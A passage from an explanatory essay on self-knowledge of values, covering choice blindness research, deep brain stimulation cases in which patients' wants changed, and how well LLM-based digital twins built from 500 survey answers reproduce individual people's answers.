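In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argued in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many participants do notice when their choices are swapped. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, while 64 participants in two experiments chose between photographs or faces. In the first experiment, a computer swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported anything. When told about the trick afterwards, participants could also identify some swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to accuse an experimenter, or may not care which picture they get. Rieznik and colleagues found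 something similar in Argentina, where people were less confident in reversed answers even when they did not correct them.

The experiments used pictures, so they don't settle what happens with moral opinions. Pupils can also react to something a person is not aware of. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain why opinions were still different on a paper questionnaire a week later. Even so, participants probably know more than they report, and the rates of unreported swaps overstate how little they know themselves. Wu points out that this makes no difference to whoever collects the answers, since a rater who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same wrong label as one who never noticed.

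### Misreading a value or constructing a preference

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett illustrate the possible explanations with Helena, who buys a blue dress because it is brighter than a grey one. The shop assistant packs the grey dress by mistake. At home, Helena takes it out of the bag and tells her flatmate that she chose it because it was more elegant. On the "choice error" reading, she still prefers the blue dress and is mistaken about her preference. On the "choice change" reading, she now prefers the grey dress, and her only mistake is thinking that she always did.

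They favour choice change in at least some cases, particularly moral and political ones. People defend the new view sincerely, and their later answers agree with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with a lasting false belief about her own opinions would give the same answers. Her behaviour when acting on the new opinion required a sacrifice would be more informative.

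Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, developed a more radical idea, which is that people often have no preference until somebody asks. In an experiment from 1971, they offered people pairs of gambles such as these:

- **Safer gamble:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier gamble:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

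The safer gamble pays $3.95 on average and the riskier one $3.94. Many people chose to play the safer gamble but then demanded a higher price for selling the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had picked the safer gamble. They seem to have focused on the odds when choosing, but started from the size of the prize when setting a price. If so, we can't treat one answer as their true preference and the other as a distortion of it. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people have to construct preferences when the options are unfamiliar, when the things they want conflict, or when they must turn feelings into numbers. Still, the participants presumably wanted more money rather than less however they were asked, so not all of their preferences were constructed.

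The readings have different consequences for someone whose values are about to be recorded. If Marta misreads a value she already has, the record will be inaccurate, but more evidence should improve it, such as another interview next month or a look at what she did last year. If she constructs her answer on the spot, there may be nothing for the record to match, and a second interview with different wording could produce a different answer that is equally hers. The interviewer would then be helping to create the preference, so Marta should care about who asks the questions and what they show her first. It would make no sense to require her to know such a preference beforehand, since she could only decide afterwards whether to endorse it.

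Strandberg and colleagues lean towards a middle position, in which people to some degree work out their attitudes anew each time, partly from what they seem to have said before.

### Stable priorities and self-knowledge from evidence

Broad values seem much steadier than answers about particular policies. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten types, including security, achievement and benevolence, and his questionnaires measure how much each matters to a person compared with the rest. When researchers survey the same adults again years later, those who cared more than most about security usually still do. Strandberg and colleagues also mention a study in which people's party allegiance held steady for almost four decades.

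This is compatible with the tricks, because many of the statements in the 2012 survey required a trade-off. Someone who values both privacy and public welfare can argue sincerely for either side without giving up either value. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues still listed personal values among the areas that choice blindness researchers had yet to explore.

But a stable answer need not be a correct one, and Marta's answer about health is not.

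Philosophers disagree about how people could find out that they are wrong about their own values. Richard Moran holds that people have a special authority about their own attitudes because they can make up their minds by considering reasons. Choice blindness poses a problem for this view, since participants gave fluent reasons for opinions they had rejected minutes earlier. Quassim Cassam, in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), argues that people infer their values and character from evidence, including what they do, feel and catch themselves thinking. On his account, the participants in the park reasoned sensibly from bad evidence when they saw their own rating beside a statement and concluded that they agreed with it.

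On Cassam's view, ordinary people can know themselves, but doing so takes work and can go wrong. Marta already has useful evidence in her cancelled appointments and her evenings with her father, and a friend might interpret it better than she does. Moran's view captures what inference leaves out, that Marta can also decide what to care about from now on. A record of her past conduct would not include that decision.

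### What this means for recording someone's values

A rule that people must know their values accurately before anyone records them would exclude most people. In Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments, only 28% and 30% of participants corrected both reversals of answers they had given minutes before. Even correcting both would not show that someone knows their own values. Marta's opinion that health comes first is mistaken, but she would probably notice at once if a survey reversed it, because she remembers holding it.

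A record from a single occasion has the opposite problem. It excludes no one, but it may preserve an accident of the questioning. If an interviewer happens to visit Marta in the week her father goes into hospital, her answers may be about nothing else. Asking her to check the file is a poor safeguard, because she might accept a wrong entry, explain it convincingly and believe it more firmly afterwards. It would be better to ask her again some weeks later, in different words, before showing her her first answers. The interviewer should also ask how sure she is of each answer. In the second Swedish experiment, average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the reversals that people corrected and 58 for those they accepted.

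Asking Marta for her reasons is risky because it may change her answers. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a study in which people changed their assessment of their romantic relationship after listing reasons for how it was going. In related work, people who gave no reasons better predicted whether the relationship would last. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from inventing criteria to fit the choice. Yet Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also recommend that people put into words the reasons for their most cherished commitments, because this makes the commitments harder for anyone else to shift. That would help Marta once she has compared her answers with how she actually lives, but at the first interview it would strengthen her attachment to the wrong answer.

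## Deep brain stimulation and patients whose wants changed

Deep brain stimulation, in which an implant sends electric current into the brain, can change a patient's mood, caution or spending for as long as the current flows. Doctors have used it for more than thirty years, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and Medtronic (2025), which makes the implants, says it has treated more than 185,000 people. Most of them wanted relief from symptoms such as tremor and stiffness, so any change in what they cared about was a side effect.

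An ordinary stimulator runs at settings a doctor has chosen and makes no decisions for the patient. It is still the closest thing to integration that researchers have studied in patients. Unlike with Merge, doctors can test its effect by switching it off and asking the same person the same question again.

### How a stimulator can change what someone wants

A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, which is about the size of a coffee bean. Nobody is sure how the current works. Meier and D'Sa (2025) write in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that the usual hypothesis is that the current silences the neurons around the electrode much as destroying them would, but only while it is on.

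The nucleus helps control movement, but parts of it belong to circuits for emotion and motivation. It is so small that current meant for one part easily reaches another. Malta's health ministry (2024) lists depression, mania, aggression, compulsive gambling and personality changes among the reported side effects.

The nucleus also seems to act as a brake on decisions. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2007 that people normally slow down when two options are almost equally good, whereas patients with their stimulators on sped up. Such a patient might value thrift as much as before and still buy a car on impulse, because he signs the contract before he thinks of the cost. His family couldn't tell from the purchase alone whether he had stopped caring about money.

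The stimulator isn't always the cause when a patient's wants change. Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine can cause compulsive gambling too, and doctors usually lower the dose after surgery, which can leave patients apathetic. If a patient loses interest in his garden in the year after surgery, the cause could be the stimulation, the lower dose or the disease.

Martijn Beudel, a neurologist in Amsterdam, explains in Skipr's *Nieuwe techniek ingezet bij parkinson verschijnselen* that the electrodes of an *adaptive* stimulator continuously measure brain signals that indicate how severe the symptoms are. Software then raises or lowers the current. In one version, the current changes when the signal crosses a single threshold. In another, it changes to keep the signal between two thresholds. Medtronic (2025) announced approval for the European Union and the United Kingdom on 13 January, and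 US approval followed on 24 February. Also in January, Amsterdam UMC treated a patient outside a study, according to SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025).

Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025) reports that the US approval was based on a trial with 68 participants. A medical journal published the results that September, and the company claims in *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) that they show effectiveness and long-term safety.

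The software automatically adjusts the current from moment to moment in response to signs of stiffness and slowness. Nobody designed it to manage what patients want. But if a patient's mood depends on the current, her mood might rise and fall with it, and neither she nor her doctor would have chosen the change.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

The best-known case comes from the Netherlands. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help.

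His doctors adjusted the settings. His mood returned to normal, along with his insight and judgement, but his movement became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting between the two that gave him both a clear mind and a usable body. That left two places where he could live:

- **A nursing home**, with the stimulation reduced. He would be severely disabled but mentally well.
- **A chronic psychiatric ward**, with the stimulation up. He would be manic but could move acceptably and manage everyday tasks such as washing and dressing.

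The doctors first had to decide which state to ask him in. They considered him mentally incompetent when manic but competent to decide about his own treatment when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him without stimulation. He chose the psychiatric ward, and he was legally committed to the regional hospital on the basis of his own wishes.

The doctors picked the state in which he could reason about the decision, so they did not have to say which state was the real him. Competence requires much less than self-knowledge does. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the law in England and Wales, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Marta could easily do all of this, even though she wrongly believes that she puts health first.

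His choice is harder to reconcile with the surveys about identity, in which people thought that losing one's moral character changed a person more than almost anything else. He accepted losing his judgement so that he could get out of bed. Because he had lived in both states, he knew more about the transformative experience he was choosing than a customer of Merge could. But he may have remembered the mania as better than it had been for the people around him.

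Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease progressed. Meier and D'Sa leave this out of their short retelling, in which he declined when the device was activated. The narrowing matters here because even a thorough interview before surgery could hardly have prepared him for a dilemma that took three years to develop.

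His earlier wish to be able to move around still determined where he lived. But by then he was no longer competent to make or reverse that choice, and people disagree about how much weight earlier wishes should have in such a case.

### Patients who felt like strangers to themselves

Most patients never face anything so stark. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 people before and 18 to 24 months after they had stimulators implanted on both sides of the brain. They measured movement, thinking, psychiatric symptoms, quality of life and social adjustment, and interviewed the patients at length without a fixed list of questions.

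Patients' movement improved markedly and their thinking did not change significantly, but their social adjustment did not improve. Of 24 couples, 17 had marital conflicts. Only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work. In the interviews, patients said they felt alienated from themselves and saw their bodies differently. Agid and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, also found that patients moved better but had trouble returning to normal life, and urged doctors to consider each patient's psychological and social situation before operating.

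The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the stimulation caused the quarrels. Recovery itself could strain a marriage if a couple has spent ten years arranging it around an illness and one of them can suddenly drive again and no longer needs a carer. Doctors had already seen this after successful epilepsy surgery and named it the "burden of normality". A patient who leaves his wife after surgery might also have wanted to leave for years.

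The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients for *I Miss Being Me* (2017). Some felt estranged from themselves after surgery, and Gilbert distinguishes two forms of this estrangement. In the "deteriorative" form, patients feel they have lost control or lost the person they used to be. In the "restorative" form, they regain strength and abilities that the illness had taken, which is welcome but can feel unfamiliar.

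Other patients feel more like themselves. Gilbert also studied an Australian woman with severe epilepsy whose implant recorded her brain activity and warned her of coming seizures. It sent no current into her brain, but its warnings made her confident enough to live as she wanted, and she came to regard the device as part of herself. When the company behind the trial ran out of money, surgeons removed it against her wishes. Reversing the change harmed her, because she felt she had lost part of who she was.

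Psychiatric patients raise a further difficulty, since their illness may have shaped what they wanted before surgery. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that a change of identity can be a benefit of treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people suffer from intrusive thoughts and rituals. By identity they mean someone's self-image, life story, values and social roles. Almost everyone has to revise these at some point, such as after a divorce, and the three think it matters more whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

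That question is awkward when the current makes the patient feel liberated. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose compulsions did not ease straight after the operation, but who suddenly felt very happy at one setting. She asked him to leave it there. He refused and switched the device off, because his job was to treat her complaints, not to make her happy. She had accepted her new mood as her own, but only while the current was producing it. One conversation in that state would be weak evidence that she endorsed the change. Denys's refusal did not test this further, though he could have asked her again with the device off.

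### Whether claims of personality change outran the evidence

In 2018 Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* that ethicists had concluded far too much from cases like these. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers about changes to personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and the self, but very few studies with data from patients. The same few cases recurred across the papers, including that of a patient who had reported feeling like an electric doll.

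Gilbert and his co-authors later pointed out that such exaggeration could hurt patients, who might delay or refuse an operation that would help them because they had read about personality changes nobody had established. *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes* raises the same concern and attributes the exaggeration to a divide between the humanities, which supplied the concepts, and the sciences, which supplied the few data.

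Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues reply in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that claims about stimulation changing personality should be toned down but not dismissed. They explain that which trial design suits the question depends on what the changes are like. Suppose that stimulation makes five patients in a hundred much bolder and another five much more timid. The average boldness would stay the same, so a trial that compared averages would find nothing. Interviews would identify the ten, but could not show how common such changes are or what caused them.

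Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen still called the possibility that patients change an important ethical concern, and did not claim that it never happens. Later work supports a cautious version of this concern. Voon and colleagues (2024), whom Meier and D'Sa cite, observed changes in risk aversion in patients who received stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Philip Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients and their spouses about mood and behaviour after surgery, and took their title from one patient's warning, "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". They chose couples who were likely to have something to report, so the interviews don't show how often such problems occur.

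Stimulation changes mood and impulse control in some patients, and the changes follow the settings closely enough that the current must be causing them. The evidence that it replaces a patient's lasting values is much weaker. The Dutch patient, for example, ran up his debts while manic, but his insight came back when his doctors changed the settings, so the mania had probably not erased what he had cared about before.

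### Asking the same patient twice

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to use the off switch systematically. They distinguish two effects of stimulation. A *threshold effect* moves a patient above or below the legal standard of competence, as it did for the Dutch patient. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to decide, they say, doctors should try the opposite setting before concluding that she can't. A *supra-threshold effect* changes which treatment a patient chooses but leaves her competent. Present procedures mostly overlook this effect, because nobody has a reason to question a competent patient's choice.

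They illustrate the second effect with Ruth, an invented Parkinson's patient who has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that tries to remove it. Her stimulator lowers her mood. She understands everything at both of her consultations, but at the first, with the device on, she finds the harder operation too risky and its recovery too long. At the second, with the device off, she feels able to face it.

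Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to proceed when the two answers differ. The table shows how each applies to Ruth, assuming her device is normally on.

| Way to proceed | What Ruth gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her answer in the usual device state | Simple operation | Her settings may have to change later |
| Follow her latest answer | Harder operation | She may have spent little time in that state |
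| Follow her earliest answer | Simple operation | She had the least time to think |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | Whatever she then decides | She is always in one state or the other |
| Change the options until both answers agree | A plan she accepts on and off | There may be no such plan |

They do not choose between these, because that would mean taking sides on what makes a preference authentic. Ruth without the current is not clearly the real Ruth, because she may have lived with the device for years and come to treat it as part of herself, and when it is off, untreated Parkinson's disease influences her.

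The fourth approach would reveal the most. The surgeons would write down Ruth's reasons word for word, change the device's state, wait for the effect, ask again, and only then show her what she had said before. Meier and D'Sa warn that patients often can't separate the effect of the current from their own thinking, and instead fit both into one coherent story. As in the choice-blindness experiments, giving reasons could also strengthen an answer, so Ruth might stick with whichever choice she had justified first. To guard against this, the surgeons could ask for her decision in both states before asking for any reasons.

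Switching off the stimulator does not completely restore the earlier person. The effects can take hours to fade, the electrodes leave scars, and long stimulation may cause slow changes in the brain. Ruth will also remember the first consultation during the second. For patients whose stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, the test could bring back severe distress or make them a danger to themselves.

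### What protected these patients

Knowing their own values in advance seems to have protected these patients least. Even perfect self-knowledge would not have stopped the mania. The Dutch patient also needed to know whether he would rather lose his judgement or his mobility, and few people could answer that before living through some of both.

A record of his values from before the surgery might have helped somebody else. If he had written that he never borrowed money, his first large debt would have been a clear warning. The record would have to cover values in particular. Schüpbach and colleagues had careful measurements from before the operation, but someone's scores for movement and thinking can hold up well while their marriage falls apart. A record also can't show whether a change is for the worse. Someone whose life has revolved around compulsions since adolescence may be better off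 without the values they recorded before surgery.

Relatives are often the first to notice a change, and they know the patient's life far better than a surgeon does. They are not neutral, though. In the French study, the patient and spouse were in conflict in 17 of 24 couples. A spouse who misses the old dependence might report a recovery as a change of character. Meier and D'Sa add that doctors need a competent patient's consent before involving a relative.

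Being able to reduce the current helped the most, because it put the Dutch patient in a state in which he could decide. It could not give him a good option, and he still had his debts. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that patients can stop taking a drug whenever they like but rely largely on their doctors to adjust a stimulator. A patient who enjoys being manic is unlikely to ask for less current, so someone else has to see the problem and persuade him, or act for him if he is no longer competent to decide.

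These safeguards work better together than separately. If Marta needed a stimulator, she could write down before the operation that her evenings with her father matter most to her. She could also ask her daughter to request a test with the device off if the visits stopped. The test would show whether the stimulation was why they had stopped. But as long as Marta remained competent, she could refuse the test, and her doctors could only recommend it.

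## Digital twins built from 500 survey answers

A digital twin answers questions in a person's place and, unlike a brain stimulator, leaves her unchanged, so researchers can test it by asking both of them the same questions. These tests show that twins reproduce the answers of people in general fairly well, but those of a particular person much less well.

### How a twin is made

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of just over 2,000 Americans. Participants answered 500 questions in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 tested mental abilities. The rest covered economic preferences, prices, well-known experiments on biased judgement, and 14 facts such as age, income and political party.

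Turning one person's answers into a twin takes three steps:

1. The researchers write out the questions and the person's answers as a single text of about 128,000 characters, roughly 20,000 words.
2. They put this text into a language model's prompt, which is the material the model processes before it responds. They add some new questions and an instruction to answer as this person would.
3. Software checks that every answer is there and falls within the permitted range. If not, it sends the request again.

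Every twin is the same model given a different person's file, and it fills any gaps in the file with what it learned in training about people in general. Suppose Marta took the survey. Her file would record that she is fifty-four, worries a good deal and puts health first, but it might contain nothing about her father. If asked whether she would take a better job in another city, her twin would have to guess from her age and her worrying.

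The file also contains Marta's mistakes about herself. Researchers score a twin against what the person says, so a twin would get full marks for repeating Marta's mistaken claim that she puts health first. Such tests measure only whether the answers match, not how she weighs her values or whether she endorses them.

### Two ways to score a twin

The first measure is *accuracy*, which depends on how far the twin's answers are from the person's:

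$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute deviation}}{\text{range}}$$

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, and the range is the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. If Marta answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

The second measure is the *correlation across people*. For a single question, it shows whether people who answered higher than others have twins that answered higher than other twins. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

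The two can disagree badly. Suppose five people rate how much they value tradition from 1 to 5, and answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. A twin that predicts 4 for everyone is one point out for two people and right for three, so the mean absolute deviation is 0.4. Dividing by the range of 4 gives 0.1, so the accuracy is 0.90, even though the twin uses no information that distinguishes one person from another. The table compares it with two others.

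| Twin | Its five answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 4 for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.90 | Undefined (scored as 0) |
| Gets the two unusual people backwards | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Puts everyone one point too low | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

The least accurate twin is the only one that identifies who cares most about tradition. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a twin given no information about the person.

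### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Researchers at Columbia and two other universities invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, fairness, politics, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They preregistered the studies, publicly filing their plans before collecting data. The team compared 1,784 people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article. *Science Advances* published the study under the same title in September 2026, and in that version Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) report the same average correlation of about 0.20.

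The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and varied how much the model was given about each person.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Almost all of the twins' gain in accuracy over random answers comes from the model's general knowledge. The full twins are 0.119 more accurate than random answers, and a model with no information about the respondents is 0.105 more accurate. Adding the other 486 answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance.

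When people answered the same Twin-2K-500 questions twice, their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 0.817. This is only a rough ceiling for the digital twins' accuracy in the mega-study, which asked different questions and asked each one once.

The correlations are more encouraging, since the 500 answers did help the model tell people apart. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the full file, although accuracy hardly changed. But the average correlation was 0.20, which is too low to rely on for judging an individual. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence.

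The errors are also hard to predict. The team asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. Their predictions were compatible with the effect on humans in all five, but with the effect on twins in only two.

### Why an earlier study reported 85%

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build agents modelled on more than 1,000 people. They reported that the agents reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with a relative accuracy of 85%. A start-up based on this work has since raised $100 million. The 85% accuracy doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.20, because the two measure different things.

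Relative accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, in this case two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers and their agents matched 68%, the relative accuracy would be 85%. The division sensibly allows for people's inconsistency, but an agent can still raise its score by predicting what most people say. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 88% on this measure in their first test. Dividing the mega-study's figures by 0.817 gives about 92% for the full twins and 90% for the model that had no information about anyone. The calculation is rough because the retest used other questions, but it shows that a model can score this high with very little information about individuals.

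Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, which they calculated across questions for each person. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that parents should look after their children, and hardly anyone agrees that cheating on taxes is fine. An agent that agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second will correlate well with almost any respondent. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlation across people for each question, so knowing how most people answer doesn't raise it.

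The questions differed too. The General Social Survey, and articles about its results, may have been in a model's training data. The interviews may have covered some of the same topics as the test questions, but outsiders can't check because the data are not public. Even so, a two-hour conversation might capture things about a person that 500 survey questions miss. The mega-study didn't test this because its twins were not built from interviews.

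### How much of a person's individuality a twin recovers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) offers a way to remove the credit for general knowledge by splitting each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average and Marta rates it 75, her deviation is +15.

They then subtract the human average from the twins' answers as well, and correlate the twins' deviations with the people's across every pairing of a person with a question. They call the square of this correlation the de-meaned $R^2$. It measures how much of the variation in people's deviations goes along with variation in their twins' deviations. In the mega-study it was 4.4% for the best version of the twins, which fits a correlation of about 0.20, whose square is 4%. This does not mean that twins got 4% of answers right. The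 figure also doesn't measure whether the deviations are the right size, so twins whose deviations were all in the right direction but half as large as they should be would still score 100%.

The 4.4% is small but not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person somebody else's twin, the figure never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

No twin could predict all of the remaining 96%, because people do not answer consistently. Twin-2K-500 repeated some questions after about four weeks, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of each deviation lasts. About 61% of the variation was stable, and they class the other 39% as noise. The noise presumably includes slips and guesses, and may also include preferences that people constructed on the spot and real changes of mind during those four weeks. The twins' de-meaned $R^2$ in that dataset was 5.3%, roughly a tenth of what a perfect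 predictor could have achieved.

The stable part has two components. The first, 6.4 percentage points of the variation, comes from some people answering higher than others on nearly everything. The second, 54.8 points, comes from how a person departs from the average on particular questions, for example by liking jazz and disliking coriander. Values would show up mainly in the second, since Marta differs from most people by caring more about some things and less about others. The twins recovered about a third of the first component but only a tenth of the second.

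People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that second component. So what Marta said about an issue last month is a far better guide to what she thinks about it than the prediction of a model that has her answers to hundreds of other questions.

Ahn and colleagues tested a predictor that, like the lazy twin in the worked example, gives everyone the average of the other participants' answers. In all four datasets they examined, it was more accurate than the language models, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It has an unfair advantage because it needs other people's answers to the same question. But it uses no information about the person, so a faithful twin ought to beat it. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with individuals' answers to several questions, and none of those six included this baseline.

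### Five distortions and what they do to values

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differ systematically from people's. The first, *insufficient individuation*, is that twins understate whatever is unusual about a person. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full twin's answers were also closer, on average, to those of a model with no information about anyone (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the person it represented (0.252). Someone who would give up a great deal for her faith may therefore get a twin whose answers rate religion as only fairly important. The answers would still reflect that value, but too weakly for it to outweigh other values that it outweighs in her own life.

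*Stereotyping* replaces a person's values with those typical of her group. The full twins were closer still, at 0.132, to twins built from demographic facts alone. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than a particular one. Such a twin can be right by luck. It might predict that Marta would look after her father because women of her age often look after their parents, but it would predict the same for a woman who had not spoken to her parents for twenty years.

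*Representation bias* means that errors are larger for some groups than for others. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

*Ideological bias* adds views that the person never expressed. Compared with the answers of the people they were modelled on, the twins' answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rated online targeting as less intrusive. This error pushes many twins' answers in the same direction, unlike the weakening of individual differences. A council that surveyed the twins of a thousand residents about cameras in the high street could find more support than the residents themselves would express, and surveying more twins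 would not correct the error.

The fifth distortion is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that the twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they model. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when those people did not. They also failed to show two quirks of consumer choice in which adding an option to a menu changes which of the original options people prefer. They did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the test but not in a new one, probably because the published result was in their training data.

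Mistakes aren't values, but a twin that loses Marta's mistakes may give the answer she would choose if she knew more. Without her fear of the doctor, the twin might say she would attend her next check-up. That prediction would be wrong, though on reflection she might wish it were right. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies.

### Whose values come across worst

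The figures by education, income and politics need careful reading because accuracy falls for anyone whose answers are unusual. In the worked example, the lazy twin scored 1.0 for the three people who answered 4 and only 0.75 for the two who did not. A twin that leans towards the average will therefore do worse for any group that differs from the average, even if the model has no particular bias against that group. Thin coverage in the training data could lower accuracy further, which Peng and colleagues also consider plausible. Whatever the cause, the least accurate twins tend to be those of people with the strongest political or religious commitments, whose decisions are likely to depend most on their values.

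Correlations were higher for questions about personality, helping others, and how people deal with technology, and lower for political questions, evaluations of things as good or bad, and topics where one answer is more respectable than another. On topics of that last kind, the twins tended to give the respectable answer. If a person privately values status or resents an obligation to a relative, her twin will probably understate this.

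Twins do better on some political questions, however. Ahn and colleagues found that they did best by far on ten Twin-2K-500 items asking whether people supported particular policies. On those items, the twins recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of stable, question-specific variation, compared with 0.4 of 49.7 points on the 29 other items. One likely reason is that the file includes the person's party and political ideology, which bear directly on support for a policy. Party and ideology may help less with the mega-study's political questions, one of which asked how people regard someone who donates to both parties.

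The twins' answers may also have a political slant. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory that lists the mega-study among its projects, reports a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of people make simulated answers more progressive. The lab may have found this mainly with personas that a language model invented, so the finding is weak evidence about twins of real people.

### Whether more data or newer models help

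More information about a person helps distinguish her from others. Ahn and colleagues found that the de-meaned $R^2$ for the mega-study's twins rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. But the amount of text seems to matter less than its content, since a summary of about 13,000 characters, a tenth of the original, worked about as well as the full record.

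Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232 when they removed the randomness from its answers. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, did worse. Models released in 2026 might do better, but this comparison gives no sign that more capable models automatically make better twins.

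In the mega-study, fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal settings using people's actual answers, raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the question-specific variation they recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. The twins differed more from one another while capturing less of how real people differ on particular questions. A researcher who checked only the spread would have counted this as a success.

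The survey files leave out much of what makes people differ on these questions. Peng and colleagues gave the same files to a conventional statistical program and trained it separately for each outcome on other participants' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Ahn and colleagues did a similar test with a simpler method and reached a de-meaned $R^2$ of 9.0% in the mega-study, about twice the language model's figure, so the files do contain more than the model extracts from them.

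Two further studies used people's own writing instead of surveys. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* had models complete a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users, based on their posts. On openness, which covers curiosity and imagination, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Without any posts the average error was 0.58, so the posts added little, and longer extracts did not consistently reduce it. GPT-4 and the small open models in this test are old, and a personality trait is not a value. Still, as in the mega-study, the predictions were worst for unusual people.

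The other study, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), used ten years of one author's messages to build a chat system that imitated that person, then tested whether friends and colleagues could tell the two apart. In each round, a judge chatted with two hidden partners about an emergency, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then guessed which one was the author. Judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the system and a human friend both impersonated the author, and judges picked the system 7 times. Both results could be due to chance.

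Even in a larger study, convincing conversation would be weak evidence about values, because friends relied partly on vocabulary and turns of phrase. A system could reproduce Marta's jokes and spelling mistakes and still choose the job in the other city. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related test in which fine-tuning better captured a person's everyday chat style, while methods that looked up old messages did better on opinions and preferences.

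### What the file has to contain

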